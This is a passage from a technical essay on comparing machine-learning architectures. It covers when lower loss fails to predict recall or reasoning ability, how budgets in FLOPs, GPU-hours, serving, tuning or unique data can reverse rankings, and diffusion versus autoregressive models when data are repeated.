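All the recurrent models of this size had lower perplexity on Wikipedia text than the plain transformer (9.20 to 9.47, compared with 9.60) and higher average scores on 13 standard tests. Someone choosing by those results would have picked a recurrent model, even though these models often fail to recall a birth year from a few pages earlier. Five names and years should easily fit in a recurrent model's memory, so Allen-Zhu thinks the difficulty is in learning what to keep. The question comes last, so a recurrent model has to store the birth years before the input shows that they are needed. A transformer can look back at every earlier token when it reaches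 the question.

The recurrent models' recall improved with size, and might improve further with longer training or different data. The models were matched in size and number of training tokens, not in compute. The recurrent models also lost their lead in perplexity when the transformer was given a small layer that mixes each token with the three before it. This layer lowered the transformer's perplexity to 9.19, slightly better than any recurrent model, and the transformer kept its advantage in recall.

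Adding a few attention layers to a recurrent model can restore much of its recall. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models for *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention*, combining six recurrent designs with different amounts of full attention. The 1.3-billion-parameter models averaged about 0.55 to 0.57 on ordinary language tests, whatever the mixture. On RULER, which tests how well models find and combine details in long texts, purely recurrent models scored about 0.1 to 0.35, compared with 0.42 for the transformer. With one attention layer for every three recurrent ones, most designs came close to the transformer's score or exceeded it. A researcher choosing the mixture by loss alone would have little reason to include that much attention.

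The recurrent layers in a hybrid also contribute to recall. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) traces how hybrids retrieve information and finds that the recurrent layers determine what to look for, and the attention layers use the result to search the text.

The ranking on recall can also depend on the length of the text. Merrill and colleagues compared Olmo 3 with the 7-billion-parameter Olmo Hybrid on RULER, using the same method to extend both models to long texts. Olmo 3 led by 95.8 to 92.8 at 4,000 tokens, but the hybrid led by 91.3 to 89.3 at 8,000 tokens and by 76.9 to 70.9 at 64,000.

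The hybrid's lead in loss carried over to most other tasks, but not immediately. After pretraining, it was ahead on mathematics and multiple-choice questions but behind on code (17.1 against 19.6) and general question answering (66.8 against 68.5). After a further stage of training on selected data, it was ahead in all five main task groups.

### Better reasoning with a higher loss

A model with a higher loss sometimes does better on particular tasks. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025) compares a 24-layer transformer with a 12-layer one that runs its layers twice, using the same compute. The looped model had a worse perplexity (7.90 against 7.40) and answered fewer factual questions from memory, but it scored 34.3 percent on math word problems, compared with 29.3 percent for the ordinary transformer.

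The advantage in mathematics was not consistent. A version that looped only its middle layers scored 28.3 percent, and one with eight layers run three times scored 28.4. The looped models were more consistent on simple reasoning exercises, such as following a chain of variable assignments, where all five scored between 51 and 57 percent, compared with 47.5 for the ordinary transformer. These exercises are artificial, but they show that an architecture with worse loss can still do better on a particular skill at the same compute.

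Mixture-of-experts models have some of the largest leads in loss, but their accuracy on mathematics problems can fall even as their loss improves. In *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025) increased the number of experts while keeping the number used for each token fixed. Training loss kept falling, and scores on TriviaQA and on HellaSwag, a common-sense test, kept rising. But on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy eventually fell in some series of models. Reinforcement learning on similar problems and taking the most common answer from 128 attempts both raised the scores, but neither removed the decline.

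One explanation is that all the models trained on 125 billion tokens, so adding experts left less data for each expert. Mathematics scores were best at around 20 tokens per parameter, counting all the experts. Nakamura and colleagues note that more data might favor more experts, even for reasoning. The decline may therefore reflect a shortage of data as much as a weakness of the architecture. Even so, the number of experts that gives the lowest loss at a given budget may not be the best for mathematics.

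### Thresholds and ceilings

Accuracy can also hide or exaggerate a lead, because it doesn't rise evenly as loss falls. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and counts as correct only if every token is correct. If a model's loss is ℓ on each token, it gives each correct token a probability of e^(−ℓ) and the whole answer a probability of e^(−10ℓ). The table compares two invented models on three tests.

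| Test | Loss per token, X | Loss per token, Y | Accuracy, X | Accuracy, Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.12% | 0.09% |
| Medium | 0.07 | 0.10 | 50% | 37% |
| Easy | 0.001 | 0.002 | 99% | 98% |

X's loss is 0.03 lower than Y's on both the hard and medium tests. There is no visible difference in accuracy on the hard test, but X scores 13 points higher on the medium one. On the easy test, Y's loss is twice X's, but their accuracies are only one point apart. A researcher who ran only the hard test might conclude that the models are equal, and one who ran only the medium test might think X has an ability that Y lacks.

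Real tests have both problems. A common recall test hides an artificial sentence, such as one giving a "magic number", in a long text. All 24 configurations in Allen-Zhu's summary scored at least 99.4 percent on this test when the text was about 500 tokens long, although the recurrent models already made mistakes with birth years at that length. The artificial sentence stands out from its surroundings, so it is easier to remember than an ordinary fact.

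At the other extreme, Allen-Zhu tested questions that require two steps. The text gives the birth years of three people, and for three more only whose birth year they share. The model must then give the birth year of someone in the second group without writing out its reasoning. Guessing among the three years gives 33 percent, and every model except the largest transformers scored within five points of that. The largest transformers reached about 50 percent, but mostly lost this advantage when the text contained 500 unrelated tokens. None of the other models had learned the skill, so their similar scores don't show that their architectures are equally good at reasoning.

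Small models often score near chance on task tests. *Muon Meets Mamba* (2026) compares two optimizers on a Mamba model with 130 million parameters. The model with the lower loss, by 0.017, had an average accuracy of 41.7 percent, against 42.0 percent for the other. At that size, scores on several of the tests are close to chance. This is a good reason to leave task tests to larger models, as ArchSpace does in its second phase.

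Comparing the compute needed to reach the same score avoids part of the problem. If a single rising curve converted loss into accuracy for both architectures, the compute multiplier would be the same for both measures, as long as the scores were away from the floor and ceiling. Olmo Hybrid's multiplier over Olmo 3 was about 1.5 for loss but about 2.0 for MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, where it matched Olmo 3's score with 49 percent less compute. The hybrid may therefore do better on MMLU than expected from its loss alone. But MMLU scores in Allen-Zhu's runs moved by 2 to 3 points between checkpoints, and a change of that size can shift the multiplier considerably where scores rise slowly with compute.

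## When is training compute the wrong budget?

Dominance is always relative to a particular budget. The comparisons so far have mostly used training compute, but someone choosing an architecture may be limited more by time, money for running the finished model, or training examples. An architecture can dominate another under one budget and do worse under a different one.

An architecture's lead in FLOPs can disappear when the budget is measured in GPU-hours. Suppose architecture A has a compute multiplier of m over B but performs FLOPs r times more slowly. B then needs m/r times as many GPU-hours as A, so A keeps its lead only if m is greater than r. Many recent language-model designs have multipliers between 1.1 and 1.6, and a modest difference in speed can cancel such a lead.

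### Which operations to count

Even a budget in FLOPs depends on which operations the researcher counts. The usual estimate for language models, 6 × parameters × tokens, leaves out the FLOPs used to compute attention scores, but these hardly matter when the inputs are short. In *How to scale your HEP ML models*, the input for each jet (a spray of particles) is about 43 tokens long, and the networks' measured FLOPs followed the estimate across more than three orders of magnitude in network size.

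The usual estimate of training compute omits the attention scores, which matter more with long texts. In an invented example, a transformer and a recurrent network reach the same loss, and by the usual estimate the transformer used 1.0 × 10^20 FLOPs and the recurrent network 1.2 × 10^20. The transformer has a width D of 2,048 and reads texts of T = 8,192 tokens, so the attention scores add a fraction T/(8D) = 8,192 ÷ 16,384, or 50 percent, to its estimate. But tokens in a language model do not attend to later tokens, so efficient code can skip half of the scores, and some researchers count only the other half.

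| Attention scores counted | Transformer | Recurrent network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 × 10^20 FLOPs | 1.20 × 10^20 FLOPs |
| Half | 1.25 × 10^20 FLOPs | 1.20 × 10^20 FLOPs |
| All | 1.50 × 10^20 FLOPs | 1.20 × 10^20 FLOPs |

The transformer wins in the first row and loses in the other two. With texts of 2,048 tokens, the scores would add at most 12.5 percent, and the transformer would win under every count.

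The usual estimate can also be too low by a factor of two. *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) compares autoregressive models, which predict each token from the ones before it, with diffusion models, which learn to fill in masked tokens and can write several at once. One type of diffusion model works through the text in blocks, and each training step processes two copies of the text, one masked and one intact. A step takes about twice the compute of an autoregressive step at the same model size, so counting the text only once would roughly halve the estimate. The researchers counted each design's operations separately, including attention and the output layer, because the usual estimate omits a different share of the operations in each.

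Parameter count is a poor substitute for compute. *The Efficiency Misnomer* (Dehghani, Arnab and colleagues, 2021) compared a standard transformer with the Universal Transformer, a looped design, and the Switch Transformer, a mixture-of-experts model. The Universal Transformer looked good when plotted against parameters but poor when plotted against FLOPs, and the Switch Transformer showed the reverse.

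Parameter count and FLOPs per image can move in opposite directions within one design. A vision transformer that cuts images into patches 8 pixels wide has 86.5 million parameters and needs 78.5 billion FLOPs per image. With patches 64 pixels wide, it has 95.3 million parameters but needs only 0.93 billion FLOPs.

### GPU-hours and wall-clock time

Eight GPUs running for an hour use eight GPU-hours but only one hour of wall-clock time, the time someone has to wait. Equal FLOPs can take unequal GPU-hours because GPUs are often idle, for example while waiting for data from memory or for one layer to finish before the next can start.

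The particle physicists timed full training steps on an H200, a recent Nvidia chip, for networks of different sizes and depths at four batch sizes. Larger batches reduced the time per jet until the chip was fully used, and small networks with small batches reached only a fraction of its peak speed. Deeper networks took more GPU-hours at equal FLOPs. So for someone with a fixed number of GPU-hours, a network shallower than the ideal shape may be the better choice, even though its loss is higher at equal FLOPs.

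Their comparison of training tasks shows the same conflict. On an A100, an older chip, their classifier takes 101 microseconds per jet when it learns five tasks and 73 when it learns one. The usual estimate gives both versions the same FLOPs at equal size, so the five-task version takes about 1.4 times as long per FLOP. It had a lower loss on the main task at every compute budget in the study, but its slower speed reduced that advantage when the physicists plotted loss against GPU-hours.

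Dehghani and colleagues found larger reversals in image recognition. EfficientNets, which were optimized for low FLOPs, were on the frontier of accuracy against FLOPs, but Swin Transformers were ahead on accuracy against speed on a V100 chip. Some changes that reduce FLOPs may make a network slower. Splitting a large weight matrix into several small ones can remove 75 percent of the FLOPs, but GPUs handle one large multiplication more efficiently than several small ones.

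The argument for keeping FLOPs is that a network needs the same number of operations on any chip, whereas its speed depends on the chip and the code. When the physicists compiled their training program into faster instructions for the chip, the same network completed 1.7 times as many steps per GPU-hour. If they had done this for only one of two identical architectures, that one would have appeared to have a multiplier of 1.7. The choice of chip also matters, since the NFNets came out slightly ahead of vision transformers on one generation of Google's chips and slightly behind on another.

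GPU-hours also tend to favor established architectures, because more people have worked on making them fast. Dehghani and colleagues warn that a method that seems faster attracts more users, who then optimize it further. A new design may be slow because of its architecture or because nobody has yet written efficient code for it, and GPU-hours don't separate the two causes.

The NanoGPT speedrun gives some idea of how far FLOPs and time diverge in practice. In this public contest, contestants train a small language model to a fixed loss as fast as they can on eight H100 chips. According to METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, contestants set 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026 and cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a factor of 31. Based on estimates of the FLOPs used, nearly all of this speedup came from using fewer FLOPs, and only about a factor of 1.1 came from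 running them faster.

The contest began with well-optimized code, so there was little room to make each operation faster. The gap between the savings in time and in FLOPs may be greater over a longer period. METR cites two estimates of the improvement since OpenAI trained GPT-2 in 2019: a 707-fold saving in wall-clock time on fixed hardware, and a saving of about 75-fold in cost. Both analysts found that the FLOPs needed fell by a factor of 1.6 to 1.7 a year, or roughly 27 to 41 over seven years. They therefore seem to disagree mainly about how much faster the chips now run each operation.

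FLOPs are a reasonable guide to training time when both architectures have mature code and similar shapes. Timing a few hundred steps of each candidate is still worth doing for anyone who already has the chips, since it takes very little compute. In a published comparison, reporting both FLOPs and GPU-hours on a named chip is useful because readers with other hardware can use the FLOPs and check how much the GPU-hours depend on speed.

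### After training

Running a widely used model can take far more compute than training it. Dehghani and colleagues cite 2019 estimates from Nvidia and Amazon that running trained models accounted for 80 to 90 percent of machine-learning work.

Suppose two architectures reach the same loss. G takes 1.0 × 10^22 FLOPs to train and has 8 billion parameters, while H takes 1.5 × 10^22 FLOPs and has 5 billion. At 2 FLOPs per parameter per token, a query of 1,000 tokens takes 1.6 × 10^13 FLOPs with G and 1.0 × 10^13 with H. The table gives the total compute for training and use.

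| Queries served | Total for G | Total for H |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 × 10^22 FLOPs | 1.5 × 10^22 FLOPs |
| 100 million | 1.2 × 10^22 FLOPs | 1.6 × 10^22 FLOPs |
| 1 billion | 2.6 × 10^22 FLOPs | 2.5 × 10^22 FLOPs |
| 10 billion | 1.7 × 10^23 FLOPs | 1.15 × 10^23 FLOPs |

G and H use the same total compute after 0.5 × 10^22 ÷ 0.6 × 10^13 queries, or about 830 million, when H's lower compute per query has offset its extra training compute. Beyond that, H uses less in total, so G might be the wrong choice for a popular product even if it dominates H on a plot against training compute.

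Diffusion models are a real example of this trade-off. A widely cited 2025 study by Nie and colleagues found that diffusion models need about 16 times as much training compute as autoregressive models to reach the same loss. Wang, He and colleagues used newer designs and measured the loss more exactly, and found a ratio of 3.0 to 12.8 at 10^20 FLOPs, depending on the design. They trained about 1,700 models, and the autoregressive ones had the lowest loss throughout the range they tested. But developers of open diffusion models report generating text about 2.5 times as fast at similar accuracy.

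The diffusion design that writes in blocks of 16 tokens needs 6.3 times the autoregressive model's training compute. If training FLOPs run equally fast for both models and the diffusion model generates text 2.5 times as fast, it uses an extra 5.3 times the autoregressive model's training GPU-hours but saves 60 percent of the serving GPU-hours. The diffusion model then uses fewer GPU-hours in total once serving the autoregressive model would take more than 5.3 ÷ 0.6, or about 9, times as many GPU-hours as training it. The threshold is about 3 times with blocks of 4 tokens and about 20 times for a diffusion model that doesn't use blocks.

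These thresholds are rough because they combine figures from different experiments. The speedup also depends on how many users the chip serves at once. An autoregressive model writes one token at a time for each user, so with only a few users it leaves most of the chip's arithmetic units idle. A diffusion model uses those idle units to write several tokens together. With enough simultaneous users, an autoregressive model already keeps the units busy, so a diffusion model would gain less.

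Total compute is the wrong measure if training and serving have different constraints. A phone app needs a model that fits in the phone's memory, however much compute its developer used for training. Recommendation systems often have to learn from new data every day, and Dehghani and colleagues argue that training can matter more than serving for these systems.

### Tuning and failed runs

The compute spent on tuning, which published totals usually leave out, can reverse a ranking. Suppose architecture A has a compute multiplier of 1.2 over B, but finding good settings takes 30 percent of the budget for A and 5 percent for B. A's final run gets the remaining 70 percent, which is equivalent to spending 0.7 × 1.2 = 84 percent of the budget on B. B's final run gets 95 percent, so B gives the better model, even though A dominates it when both are already tuned.

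The disadvantage shrinks if people can reuse the settings. Because the physicists predicted their settings from small networks, tuning took only about 2 percent of the study's 8.6 × 10^21 FLOPs. It took about 5 percent of the 97,000 GPU-hours because the tuning runs used the chips less efficiently. The rest went into the 1,219 runs that traced the frontiers, which someone who trusted those frontiers wouldn't need to repeat. The whole search may count for the first user of an unfamiliar architecture, but later users who reuse the settings may need almost no compute for tuning.

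Failed attempts are harder to include because few people report them. METR notes that the NanoGPT records show only the ideas that worked, and that nobody knows how many attempts came before each one. If an architecture's runs often diverge, meaning the loss shoots up and doesn't recover, they could waste a large share of a compute budget without appearing in a published frontier. Readers could estimate this waste if researchers reported every run they started and why it stopped.

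### Repeating the data

*Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha et al., 2025) cites estimates that the compute used to train language models grows about fourfold a year, while the supply of web text grows by 3 percent. If this continues, more training runs will have to repeat their data. On a plot against compute, the tenth pass over a text counts the same as the first, although a network usually learns less from it.

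Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, describe this decline with a formula from a 2023 study by Muennighoff and colleagues. It assumes that each pass is worth a fixed fraction of the one before, so if the first is worth 1, the k-th is worth (1 − δ)^(k−1). Adding up E passes over U unique tokens gives approximately

D′ = U + U × R × (1 − e^(−(E−1)/R)),

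where D′ is the number of fresh tokens that would be equally useful, and R = (1 − δ)/δ. After R repeats, another pass is worth about 37 percent of the first. However long training continues, D′ never exceeds (1 + R) × U.

Muennighoff and colleagues estimated R at about 15 for autoregressive models. Prabhudesai and colleagues estimated it at about 31 for autoregressive models and 500 for diffusion models. The table gives the value of repeated training in units of one pass over fresh data.

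| Passes | Value if R = 15 | Value if R = 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.7 | 4.0 |
| 16 | 10.5 | 15.8 |
| 100 | 16.0 | 91 |
| 500 | 16.0 | 317 |

Up to about four passes, repeated text is almost as good as fresh text for both kinds of model. After that, an autoregressive model gains much less from each pass.

The formula can't account for overfitting, because D′ can only rise with more passes. Kim and colleagues found that the loss of a 300-million-parameter model on new text eventually rose when they kept repeating 200 million tokens. The best number of passes also depends on the size of the network. For a network with 31.5 million parameters, the physicists found that the best number grew from 5 to 17 as they increased the number of unique jets from 10 million to 1 billion. Much larger networks benefited from only about four passes.

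### Diffusion models on a fixed dataset

Prabhudesai and colleagues trained 100 diffusion models and 100 autoregressive models on 25, 50 or 100 million unique tokens, for up to 800 epochs. After one pass over 100 million tokens, the autoregressive model had a loss of 7.07 and the diffusion model 10.65. But the autoregressive model's lowest loss was 3.71, after 50 epochs, while the best diffusion model reached 3.55 after 500. So for a fixed amount of data, the curves of loss against compute cross, with autoregressive models better at small compute budgets and diffusion models better at large ones.

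The compute at the crossing grows with the dataset. In the fitted law, it is proportional to U^2.174, where U is the amount of unique data, so doubling U multiplies it by about 4.5. With 100 million unique tokens, the crossing is at about 5 × 10^19 FLOPs. With a trillion, it would be at about 2 × 10^28, roughly 100,000 times the compute of the full Olmo Hybrid run, although extrapolating the law that far is little more than a guess. Even if the result is right, it matters mostly for small datasets.

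*Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*, a second 2025 study, also found that diffusion models learn more from each unique token when training data has to be repeated. Prabhudesai and colleagues suggest that random masking acts like extra data, because the network has to predict the same text with many different parts of it hidden. They found some support for this when they trained an autoregressive model on each text in 16 different orders, which brought its loss close to the diffusion model's.

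But the autoregressive models may have had a poor training recipe. Both kinds of model used a weight decay of 0.1, which is common when no data are repeated, but Kim and colleagues showed that this is much too low when data are repeated. With 200 million unique tokens, the best weight decay rose from 0.8 for a model with 150 million parameters to 3.2 for one with 1.4 billion. With those settings, larger models kept improving instead of overfitting.

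*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) then repeated the comparison with strong weight decay for both kinds of model. The table gives the losses for models with 257 million parameters trained on 100 million unique tokens.

| Weight decay | Autoregressive | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.88 | 3.60 |
| Strong | 3.42 | 3.48 |

The diffusion model's lead of 0.28 disappears. At two other sizes, the losses were also similar once both models had strong weight decay. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?*, another study from 2025, attributes diffusion's advantage mainly to randomly hiding tokens. It also finds that autoregressive models with dropout and weight decay can match or beat diffusion models.

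The autoregressive and diffusion models are now too close to rank, and the original gap of 0.28 came mostly from the training recipe. The autoregressive model leads by 0.06, but Xu and colleagues tuned its number of epochs, learning rate and weight decay, while they gave the diffusion model the same weight decay and left its other settings alone. The diffusion model's figure is also only an upper bound on its loss. In the fitted laws of Wang, He and colleagues, which cover training on fresh data, a diffusion model's exact loss at 10^20 FLOPs is about 0.05 below the bound. A correction of that size would remove most of the autoregressive model's lead.

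Hiding tokens may still help by itself. Xu and colleagues trained autoregressive models on an intact and a partly masked copy of each text, which lowered the loss of a 1.4-billion-parameter model from 3.347 to 3.317. They estimate that with 200 to 400 million unique tokens, adding the masked copy helps about as much as having 1.3 times as much data. The method needs an extra forward pass at every step, so it uses more compute to save data.

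### Choosing a data axis

When data are the only limit, it is better to plot loss against the number of unique training examples than against compute. At each amount of data, the researcher tunes the number of epochs, the network size and the training recipe for each architecture, then compares the best losses. A network that needs 500 epochs is at no disadvantage in this comparison as long as there is enough compute to run them.

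Kim and colleagues estimated the loss that each recipe would approach if trained on 200 million unique tokens with unlimited compute.

| Recipe | Estimated best loss | Unique data the standard recipe would need to match it |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.75 | 200 million tokens |
| Strong weight decay | 3.43 | 460 million tokens |
| Strong weight decay and ensembles | 3.17 | 1.03 billion tokens |

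The last two losses depend on extrapolating to infinitely large networks or ensembles, but much of the gain doesn't. An ensemble of five separately trained 1.4-billion-parameter models was, when tested, as good as the standard recipe with 3.75 times as much data. But running five models takes five times as much compute per query as running one, so saving data can make serving more expensive. Kim and colleagues reduced this problem by training a single 300-million-parameter model on text generated by an ensemble of eight. The single model kept 83 percent of the ensemble's improvement.

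Dataset size is also a suitable axis for comparing architectures with built-in knowledge of a problem, which often need less data but more compute per example. The physicists cite a comparison in which transformers that respect the symmetries of relativity beat ordinary ones on two fixed-size datasets of high-energy jets, but performed about the same on another jet-classification task. A plot against compute could hide an advantage like the one on the first two datasets, because the ordinary transformer could use the compute it saves on each jet to train on more jets, and in practice those extra jets may not exist.

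If the dataset is fixed, plotting loss on new examples against epochs shows when each network stops improving and starts to overfit. Comparing architectures at the same number of epochs is a poor way to rank them, since Prabhudesai and colleagues' autoregressive models did best at 50 epochs and their diffusion models at 500. Comparing each architecture at its own best epoch avoids this problem.

Most people with scarce data also have limited compute. They need a separate compute plot for the amount of unique data they have, because a frontier measured on fresh data requires more unique examples than that. A hospital with 10,000 labeled scans, for example, could compare architectures on those scans at the compute budgets available to it, training each for as many passes as helps.
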